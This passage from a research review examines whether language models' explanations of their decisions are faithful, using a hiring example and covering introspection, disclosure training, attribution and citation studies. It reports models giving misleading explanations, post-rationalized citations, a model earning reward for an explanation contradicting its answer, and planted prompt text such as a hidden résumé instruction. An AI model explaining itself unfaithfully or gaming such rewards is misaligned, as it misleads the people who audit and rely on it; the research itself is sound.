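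Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. Across the ten models for which they report it, the share of such explanations ranges from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. The term is a little too strong, because the observers might have been wrong without the explanation too, so some of these explanations may have been merely unhelpful.

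Misleading explanations were no more common when the two people in an income question differed in sex, race or age. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show that the models were free of hidden bias. If race rarely affected the answers to these questions, there were few cases where an explanation could have omitted its influence.

Studies disagree about whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. Siegel and colleagues found that they did on every metric tested. Parcalabescu and Frank could neither find nor rule out a relationship, and Mayne and colleagues report that Matton and colleagues found the opposite trend. In Mayne and colleagues' own results, NSG rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones, and they suspect that size matters only up to a modest level of ability. The disagreement is also a reason not to treat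 a result from one test as a fact about faithfulness in general.

### Would any explanation do?

An explanation might help an observer simply because it is sensible, whichever model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, then measured NSG again. They used the three strongest models in each family.

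| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, observers predicted a model's answers better from its own explanations than from another model's, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently she had joined, while Claude's cited a combination of factors, including her low salary, age and education. The researchers then asked about an employee with more education who had been there longer. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given Claude's.

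But the table also shows that the advantage is small. Explanations from other models provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, even though those models had no access to the one they were supposedly explaining. Most of the gain therefore comes from something any competent model can supply, such as a reasonable account of which facts matter.

Some of the gain also comes from correcting the observers' own errors. When a model gave the same answer to both cases, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. Stronger observers made fewer such errors and had less to gain. Explanations raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy as an observer from 79.4% to 84.2% (an NSG of 23%) and Qwen3-32B's from 65.0% to 76.9% (an NSG of 34%). NSG therefore depends partly on the observer, and the score might be different again with a human recruiter.

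### Which objections remain

Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss simulatability, but their objections still apply to it. Mayne and colleagues answer the objection about chance fairly well. They ran two models repeatedly on the same questions and calculated the NSG of an imaginary observer who always predicts the model's most common answer. This observer would score 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%. Random variation therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

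This is conclusive for averages but not for individual explanations. In the main experiment, each model answered each question only once, so an explanation may look misleading because the second answer differed by chance.

Their answer on prompt sensitivity is weaker. They rewrote the opening of the prompt for three datasets, for example by telling Qwen3-32B it was a cardiologist instead of a medical assistant. NSG stayed between 26% and 30%, but they tested only one model and a few changes of role. They did not test whether a trivial change, such as a missing comma, would reverse the individual answers the observers were trying to predict.

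Testing explanations on real cases avoids unnatural edits, but it can't separate facts that always occur together. Suppose that, as in the bias audit example, the applicants with three years of experience are exactly those with a degree. A model that looks only at degrees could cite experience as the reason for every decision. An observer who believed it would predict every answer correctly, so the false explanations would get a perfect NSG. Artificial edits can change one fact without the other, so researchers have to choose between natural cases and informative ones.

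Parcalabescu and Frank's objection also applies to NSG, which depends only on what models write. The small advantage of a model's own explanations suggests that they contain something specific to that model. It does not establish that the model observed its own reasoning, because a model that weighs education heavily when it decides may also tend to write about education when it explains.

Finally, the main results concern yes-or-no questions built from tables. An employee in these datasets has only a handful of features, such as a salary band and a commuting distance, so it is easy to find another who differs in one or two. Résumés differ in many more ways, and no database contains a near-copy of the engineer's. Mayne and colleagues also applied their method to written questions about social stereotypes, but they needed a language model to produce the altered versions, which brings back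 the problem of artificial edits. They leave open how to measure NSG when the output is free text, such as a summary or a letter.

They also warn that NSG is an average and may not be enough where a single failure is serious. A company could truthfully tell the engineer that its model's explanations remove a third of an observer's errors, but she would not know whether the explanation she was given was misleading.

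## Whether models know their own reasons, and training them to say so

The company could respond to the engineer's doubts by training its model to explain itself better. How well this works depends on what information the model has about its own decisions. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people feel in themselves but others have to infer. Philosophers call this direct knowledge of one's own states privileged access. Without something similar, a model's account of a rejection is no better informed than one from an outsider who reads the same résumé and verdict.

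### The sceptical argument

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that models have no access to the process that produced their outputs. When a recruiter asks a model to explain its verdict, the program runs the model again to predict more text. An explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on things like the training data, the parameters or the activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to each token). If the model cannot consult these, its explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the verdict and the explanation in one prompt does not help, because the model generates both in the same way. Sarkar calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

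Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had checked by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT said it was. Sarkar suggests that chatbots should instead tell users they cannot explain their own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against the answer.

The weak point in the argument is its "if" clause. As a model writes an explanation, it uses the activations from earlier in the conversation as well as the words. These include the activations from which it computed "reject", so some information about how it reached that answer is available. Ordinary training does not force the model to use this information when it explains itself, and the model may be unable to put the relevant parts into words. But researchers can test whether its explanations draw on this information.

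### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

If a model has private information about itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same evidence. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this with questions about hypothetical answers. For example, they asked what the second character of a model's response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

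The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same kind and number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. When they reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. General ability cannot explain the difference, since each model predicted itself better than the other model did.

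They also checked whether a model had merely memorised facts about itself. They trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour, but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would write, then reading off the second character of that text. This would explain why the models failed to predict things about longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since they could not work out a whole story before answering.

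A model that can simulate its answer may not be able to identify what caused it. To find out whether the recruiter's remark "she seems weak to me" led to the rejection, the model would have to simulate its verdict with and without the remark and compare the two. Binder and colleagues tried a similar test by training models to predict whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would change an answer. Llama predicted its own reactions with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%, so the advantage of self-prediction disappeared on the task most like the engineer's question.

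Later results conflict with the earlier ones. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain themselves did so better than other models trained to explain them, even when the other models were more capable. This held for explaining the effects of removing parts of the input, which is much closer to what the engineer wants to know. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in leading models, using a benchmark designed to measure it.

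But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that models had no such advantage in predicting themselves. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Both improved, including on prompts from a source they had not trained on, but each model predicted the other equally well after training on the other's data. The models seem to have learned patterns in their own behavior that another model can also learn.

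Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models without training them first. A model's knowledge of grammar shows in the probabilities it gives to sentences, so the researchers checked whether its answer to "Is this sentence grammatical?" matched those probabilities. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

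Even an accurate self-report may not require private information. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes an experiment in which a model estimated its own temperature setting from text it had just written. Another model that read the same prompt and text did just as well, presumably because high temperatures produce stranger prose.

### Planting a thought

Predictions test self-knowledge only indirectly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed the activations of Claude models and checked whether the models reported the change. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

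He first computed a pattern of activations for each of 50 words. For "dust", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust", recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average activations for other words. The result roughly represented the idea of dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the dust pattern to its activations.

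In one success, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that "dust" felt artificially prominent in its processing. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, name the right concept and report an injected thought before mentioning the word itself, because a model that had already written the word could infer the thought from its own text. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best network layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

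It failed most of the time. It once answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed," while the pattern for "ocean" was in its activations. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

Another of his experiments bears more directly on Sarkar's argument. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, where it made no sense, and when he asked about it, the model called it an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before that point, the model called the word intentional. The visible text was the same both times, so the model's account of its own output must have depended on earlier activations. But Lindsey had chosen the word in both cases, so the model's claim that it was intentional was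 false, even though that claim drew on its internal state.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a replication in Qwen-32B, an open model. The researchers injected the concept only during the first part of the conversation, so when they asked about it, the only traces were in stored activations. The results depended heavily on the prompt. Background information about introspection helped Qwen-32B but lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75.2% to 37.9%.

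*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) suggests that models can detect an injected concept without reliably identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies at the most sensitive layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of coherent replies at any layer. When it named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time.

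The researchers conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but cannot identify it, and then guess. Wrong guesses did not resemble the injected concept, which suggests that the models lacked even partial access to its content. When the researchers replaced "Ok" in the model's earlier reply with the concept word, the model became much better at naming the concept but only slightly better at detecting the injection.

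Some of the apparent detections were also false. At many layers, the models were as likely to say "yes" when asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought as when asked about themselves. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen said "yes" 29% of the time when asked if it felt as though it had hands. It said "yes" more often to the question about its own injected thoughts, which is why Lederman and Mahowald still think it detects something.

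A model that explains a rejection may be in a similar position. Just as "apple" is a common noun, "too little experience" is a common reason for rejecting applicants, so the model could give it without knowing what had lowered the applicant's chances. This is only an analogy, because an ordinary rejection involves no foreign pattern for the model to notice. Lindsey also warns that it is unclear how his results translate to natural conditions.

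### Rewarding a model for naming an influence

Whatever models can report without special training, researchers can reward them for reporting more. Cheah and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, in four steps:

1. **Build a pair of inputs.** The researchers take a question and make a second version with something inserted. This is either a random word, such as "smilingly", or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is B". The opinion always favours a wrong answer.
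2. **Check for influence.** The model answers both versions at temperature zero. If the answers differ, the insertion influenced the decision.
3. **Check for a mention.** In a new conversation, the model sees the altered question with its own answer and writes an explanation. A program searches the explanation for the insertion.
4. **Reward agreement.** The explanation earns 1 if it mentions an influential insertion or leaves out an uninfluential one, and 0 otherwise.

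The model writes 16 explanations for each question, and the training program makes the better ones more likely. In the standard version of this method, each explanation's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an insertion changed the answer, and the 4 explanations that mention it receive a reward of 1 while the other 12 receive 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so those four score (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7 and the other twelve score (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.6. If none of the 16 mentions the insertion, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

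The researchers measured the results with the Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. They trained each model on one kind of insertion and tested it on new questions from the same two tasks, then on two other tasks.

| Model and insertion | Same tasks, before | Same tasks, after | Other tasks, before | Other tasks, after |
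|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |

The gains on the original tasks are large. Half the insertions in the data were influential, so if a model made both kinds of error equally often, a score of 0.664 would mean it was right about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the other tasks, only opinions show a clear gain, and the scores for random words stay close to zero.

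Opinions may be easier because they always favour a wrong answer, so if the model gives that answer, the opinion probably swayed it. A model could therefore learn to mention the teacher whenever it agrees with the teacher, without using any information about its internal processing. An outsider who saw the question and the answer could apply the same rule. Random words give no such clue about whether they influenced the answer. Training a second model to write the explanations would have tested this, but the study did not include one.

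Cheah and colleagues also tried supervised training, teaching the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed its decision. The correlation between its answers and the truth rose from near zero to above 0.6 in the best cases, although some figures in the paper's text do not match its tables. But when asked to explain their decisions, the trained models still tended not to mention the inserted word's influence, and often claimed that it had made no difference.

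Training a model to disclose one kind of insertion did little to improve its disclosure of the other. The best result was a score of 0.178 for Llama. According to the paper's text, Llama was trained on random words and tested on opinions, but the table shows the reverse. Qwen showed no such transfer. A hiring model trained to disclose the influence of a recruiter's remark may therefore still fail to disclose the influence of a name.

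### Did the models game the reward?

A model might earn the reward without explaining anything better. Always mentioning the insertion, or never mentioning it, would earn only 0.5 on average, because half the insertions were influential. A model could also copy large parts of the question to be sure of including the insertion, but the researchers found no significant increase in copying. The explanations did become shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion. This lowers the risk of mentioning an irrelevant word but also gives the reader less information.

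The reward also doesn't depend on whether the explanation makes sense. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and inserting the word "tutorially" changed Llama's answer to the option that Remy would make sure the directions were accurate. The trained model then explained that Remy would continue "without worrying about making sure they are accurate". This explanation contradicts the model's answer, but it received the full reward because the same sentence contained "tutorially".

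Cheah and colleagues also labelled which insertions were influential before training and did not update the labels afterwards. If training changed the model's answers, the model may have been rewarded for admitting influences that no longer existed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions shifting to match the old labels.

### Training on measured influences

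Another approach is to measure what influenced each answer and train the model to report it. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with two versions of Tulu 2, an older open model. They hid each word of a text in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell:

influence of a word = P(answer with the word) − P(answer with the word hidden)

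In "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, the most influential word might be "hate". The researchers used that word to construct three explanations: one that names it, one that repeats the sentence with the word blacked out, and one that replaces it to reverse the classification, as in "I love waking up early". The researchers trained the models on 50,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones to preserve the models' other abilities.

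An explanation passed the test if changing the text as it indicated reversed the model's answer. Training raised the pass rate in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and type of explanation. On the sentiment task, the larger model's pass rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% when it named a word and from 30.3% to 59.5% when it rewrote the sentence. Training on correct answers without explanations mostly did not help, so the benefit came from the explanations.

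Hiding one word is often not enough to reverse an answer, which helps explain why the pass rate was only 25.5%. Even the explanations the researchers constructed for the larger model passed only 30.4% of the time. When they let the models name several words, the larger model's pass rate rose from 23.4% before training to 43.5% after. Training on one type of explanation also improved the others, which suggests that the models learned more than a format.

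In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) trained models to report how much weight they gave to each factor in a decision. A hiring model, for example, might report that it weighed experience twice as heavily as education. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind in which researchers first fine-tuned two models to have random preferences, so that the weights could not be guessed from common sense. After the models were trained on accurate reports, the correlation between reported and actual weights in new domains reached 0.74 for one model and 0.75 for the other. For preferences the models already had, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

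These reports would be very useful to an auditor, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that they may be facts the model has stored about itself rather than observations of a decision as it happens. A model might correctly report that it usually gives experience the most weight, even when an unusual date format caused a particular rejection.

### Influences that nobody thought to vary

With all these training methods, researchers must measure an influence before they can teach the model to report it. Cheah and colleagues need to know only the effect of what they inserted, so they accept that the decision's other causes remain unknown. If the company trains its model to report only the influence of recruiters' remarks and applicants' names, the model is never rewarded for disclosing that a résumé lost because it came first or because of the program the applicant used to write her cover letter.

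The reward can discourage a correct explanation. If an applicant lacks both the experience and a compulsory licence, adding only the experience doesn't change the verdict, so the reward would count her experience as irrelevant and penalise the model for mentioning it. The same happens if a remark raises the chance of rejection from 55% to 95%, because at temperature zero the model rejects her with or without the remark.

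For influences the company does vary, training could still make explanations more informative. Suppose a recruiter's remark changes a hiring model's verdict in 10% of cases. Suppose the model mentions the remark in 83% of the cases where it changed the verdict and in 17% of the cases where it did not, roughly the rates that a score of 0.664 implies. The chance that the remark changed the verdict then rises from 10% to about 35% if the model mentions it, and falls to about 2% if the model does not.

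The engineer would then have some reason to believe that a remark was not why she was denied the interview, provided the training worked as well on résumés as on the test questions. If nobody had varied the college on a résumé during training, she would have no such reason to rule out her college just because the model didn't mention it.

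## Tracing an output to the prompt, to cited sources and to training data

The company can also look for the cause of the engineer's rejection without asking the model for an explanation. Attribution methods estimate what the model would have produced without a particular phrase in the prompt, a document that the system looked up, or a document in the training data. Anyone with access to a model can delete a phrase from the prompt and run the model again, but almost nobody can afford to retrain a large model without one document, so claims about training data are much harder to check.

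### Removing phrases from the prompt

Suppose the engineer's résumé contains three phrases that might count against her: "one year as a developer", "left university before graduating" and "captain of the women's chess team". The company deletes each combination of them in turn and records the probability that the model outputs "reject". The probabilities are invented.

| Phrases left in the résumé | Probability of "reject" |
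|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Chess | 16% |
| Experience | 70% |
| University | 70% |
| Experience and chess | 76% |
| University and chess | 76% |
| Experience and university | 82% |
| All three | 88% |

Occlusion, the simplest method, removes one phrase at a time from the full résumé. Without the phrase about experience, the probability of rejection falls from 88% to 76%, so that phrase scores 12 points. The university phrase also scores 12, and the chess phrase scores 6. The three scores add up to 30 points, but removing all three phrases lowers the probability by 78 points. Experience and university each look fairly unimportant because either one alone is nearly enough for a rejection.

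Shapley values, which CC-SHAP uses to compare answers with explanations, come from game theory and share out the whole 78 points. One adds the phrases to the empty version in every possible order and averages how much each phrase raises the probability when it arrives. The experience phrase adds 60 points if it arrives before the university phrase and 12 if it arrives after. Each happens in three of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is:

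(3 × 60 + 3 × 12) / 6 = 36

The university phrase also gets 36 and the chess phrase gets 6, which makes 78.

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", approximates the model with a simpler formula. A program makes many copies of the input with random pieces missing, records the output for each copy, and finds the weighted sum that best predicts those outputs. Copies that are closer to the original count for more. If all eight versions of the résumé counted equally, the best formula would be:

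percentage chance of "reject" ≈ 22 + 36 × experience + 36 × university + 6 × chess

Each phrase counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. The scores happen to equal the Shapley values here, but the formula is off by 12 points for every version of the résumé. It predicts a 100% chance of rejection for the full one because a sum can't express that either of two phrases is nearly enough for rejection on its own. If the fit gave almost all the weight to the full résumé and the copies missing one phrase, the scores would instead be close to 12, 12 and 6.

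So the experience phrase can score 12 or 36 points with no change in the model. The engineer should use the 12 if she wants to know what deleting that line would have done, because the 36 is an average that includes several résumés she never sent.

She can't learn from either number how three years of experience would have affected the result, because deleting the line removes any mention of how long she worked as a developer. These methods also can't score missing information. If her résumé didn't mention a degree, there would be no phrase to remove, even if the missing degree was the reason for the rejection.

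### When the output is a paragraph

A verdict such as "reject" has a single probability that can rise or fall. The probability of a paragraph is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so it is tiny. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 90%, the paragraph's probability is about 0.003%. Programs therefore usually compare the logarithms of these probabilities.

If someone deletes a phrase from the prompt, the model might write the same rejection in different words. To avoid comparing two texts, most methods keep the original paragraph and calculate its probability given the shorter prompt. They therefore count a harmless change of wording as an effect of the deletion.

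The result also depends on which part of the output one traces. Suppose the model writes "Reject, because of too little experience". The stated reason might trace back to the line about the applicant's one year as a developer, while the verdict traces back to the recruiter's remark that she seems weak. If the company showed her only the trace for the stated reason, a false explanation would look well supported.

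Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, present a method for tracing either a whole output or a selected statement to the text in the prompt. It has four steps:

1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Keep or drop each sentence at random, then calculate the probability *p* of the original output. Repeat this with other random selections.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value and so suit a weighted sum better than probabilities do.
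4. Fit a weighted sum to the results with LASSO, a technique that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero.

The fitted formula is:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it is not, and *w*₁ is that sentence's score. Removing a sentence with a score of 3 would cut a probability of 90% to about 31%.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. There are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to choose which sentences to keep, but 32 random selections were enough to fit the formula because only two sentences had much effect. Removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98 runs. It would also not reveal the effect of a fact that the text states twice, because deleting either sentence leaves the other. A random selection omits both about a quarter of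 the time.

The formula worked well here because the effect of removing both sentences was about the sum of the effects of removing each one. It would work less well for the engineer's résumé, even with log-odds, because experience and university overlap.

Anyone who can run the model can check these scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sentences to see how far the probability of the output fell, and tested whether the scores predicted the effects of further random deletions. They did this for question answering and news summaries with two small models, and report that ContextCite was effective at finding the sentences responsible. They also used it to find text planted to control the model's answer. A recruiter could use it to find a hidden instruction in a résumé to recommend the applicant.

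### Whether a cited passage supports the answer

Many systems search a collection of documents before they answer and put the best matches in the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. A hiring assistant might find the company's recruitment policy and write, "This post requires three years of experience [2]."

Some systems write the answer first and then search for supporting documents. Others give the model documents to read but still add the citations later, in a separate search. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls both approaches unfaithful by design, because the citations do not reflect how the model produced the answer. Citations that a model writes as part of its answer may reflect which passages it used, but this is not guaranteed.

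The benchmark ALCE, from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), tests whether the passages a model cites support its answer. It does this with TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to detect whether one text implies another (*Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, 2024). The two main scores are citation recall, the share of sentences that their cited passages imply, and citation precision, the share of citations that help to support a sentence (*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, 2024).

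Suppose an answer has four sentences and five citations. If the cited passages support three of the sentences, recall is 75%, and if four of the citations help, precision is 80%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / (0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.77

The automatic scores matched human judgments 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The automatic judge can't detect partial support, and when it marked a citation irrelevant, human annotators disagreed about a third of the time.

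On this benchmark, even the best systems of 2023 gave complete support for only about half of their answers, according to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026). Newer models may do much better. But even a perfect score would show only that the cited passages agree with the answer, and a model could get that score without having used the passages to produce the answer.

### Whether the model used the passage it cites

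Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a policy and writes that a job requires five years of experience, there may be no source that supports the statement, but the misread sentence still caused it.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited passage both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model has already learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It writes "Berlin" and then cites a passage that supports this answer. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the passage. They call this post-rationalization.

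One way to test whether a model used a passage is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the passage mattered. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model might have used the passage when it was there and relied on its training when it was not. *ProvenAI* (2026) therefore separately scores whether the answer is right, whether the citations name the documents that contain it, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

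Wallat and colleagues tested whether planted words could mislead a model about which passages to cite. They asked Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents, to answer questions using five passages. They then copied a few words from a cited statement into a different passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of the cases they counted when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was a random document.

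Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, point out that this experiment lacked a control, because it didn't measure how often the model would cite the same passage without the planted words. Their own results show why this matters. When they planted words in passages that Qwen2.5-7B had already cited for another statement, its new answers cited those passages 79 to 90% of the time. Without the planted words, the rate was 100%, because they had chosen only passages that the model had cited.

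Their main experiment used passages that the model had not cited for the statement, so the citation rate without planted words was zero. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

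The citation moved in this way in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% of cases on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia questions. The three sets combined give 145 of 1,123, closer to one in eight.

More importantly, this is the share of citations that planted words can change, not the share that were unfaithful to begin with. The model may well have used the article about Ledger for its first answer, and a citation that did not change may have been a post-rationalization all along. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may have been following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage now contained words from the answer.

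The experiment does show that wording alone can determine a citation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and similarly found that whether the model added a citation depended heavily on shallow cues such as matching names.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None was detectably better at citing than the original model, and one was slightly worse on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected a difference of 7 percentage points or more. The lack of improvement makes sense, because an agent gets the same reward for a correct answer whichever passage it cites. But the agents normally run their own searches, and here they had to use five passages that Khan and Bhuyan supplied.

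A recruiter who opens source [2] and finds the three-year rule can confirm that the rule exists, but not that the model rejected the engineer because of it.

### Estimating the effect of a training document

For training data, the question is whether the model would have produced the same output if a document had not been in its training set. Influence functions estimate this without retraining. As Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, describe them, they answer how a model's parameters, and therefore its outputs, would change if one more text were added to the training set. The effect of removing a text is roughly the same with the sign reversed. In outline, the influence of a document *z* is:

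influence(*z*) = ∇log P(output)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇log P(*z*)

The last term is the direction in which training on the document moves the parameters. *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the model's average training error rises as the parameters move, so its inverse shrinks any movement that would make the model worse on the rest of the training data. The first term measures how a change in the parameters affects the probability of the output.

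In a model with one parameter, the document's gradient might be 2, the Hessian 4 and the output's gradient 3. The influence would then be 3 × 2/4 = 1.5. But in a training set of a million documents, each has a weight of about one millionth, so adding this one would raise the log-probability of the output by only about 0.0000015. A single document will rarely determine an output unless it contains something that few others do.

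A model with 52 billion parameters has a Hessian with 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns, which is far too large to calculate. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation to apply influence functions to models of up to that size. Surprisingly, a text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order. This may reflect how these models learn, but it means that a document can state exactly the right fact and have almost no measured influence.

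*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests. The paper gives three reasons: the approximation introduces errors, fine-tuning may stop before the parameters settle, and parameters can change without a corresponding change in behaviour. A better approximation would fix only the first problem.

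### Matching the output to training text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the model's words. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the steps. The program starts from each word of the output and finds the longest passage that appears word for word in the training data. It trims the matches so that they don't break words, then discards any that lie inside a longer match. For a short biography of Celine Dion, the matches included "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The program then ranks the documents that contain these passages by how well their words match.

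A match proves that the words were in the training data, which is useful to someone who suspects copying, but it is weak evidence about cause. If OLMoTrace searched for "too little experience", it would probably find many documents, and deleting any one of them would leave the rest. OLMoTrace can also miss the true source if the model changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested how well tools could find the sources of computer code after its variables were renamed. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens it did much worse than a rival method, because each new name broke up the match.

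A document can support an output without having caused it, for example when it is one of a thousand pages that state the same fact. It can also help cause an output without supporting it, as thousands of old rejection letters might have made a model more likely to write "reject" though none of them mentions the engineer. Researchers sometimes set out to find causes but measure support instead. According to *TRAK* (2023), "fact tracing" aims to find the training examples that cause a model to state a fact, but the benchmark scores methods on finding texts that express that fact.

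### A test with invented articles

Real training data makes attribution hard to test because the same fact appears in many places. For *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) therefore had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They trained nine small open models further on these articles and asked them short questions about the content. An attribution method then had to find the right article from the model's answer.

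The researchers also wrote paraphrases, which counted as correct sources, and "anti-documents", which have the same subject and much of the same wording as the original but leave out or change the facts that answer the questions. Someone who searches only for similar text will easily mistake an anti-document for the source.

They compared eleven ordinary text-search methods with a ranking model they had trained to tell real sources from lookalikes. The table shows how often the top ten results included a correct source, averaged over the nine models.

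| Form of the question | Best text-search method | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Set in a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

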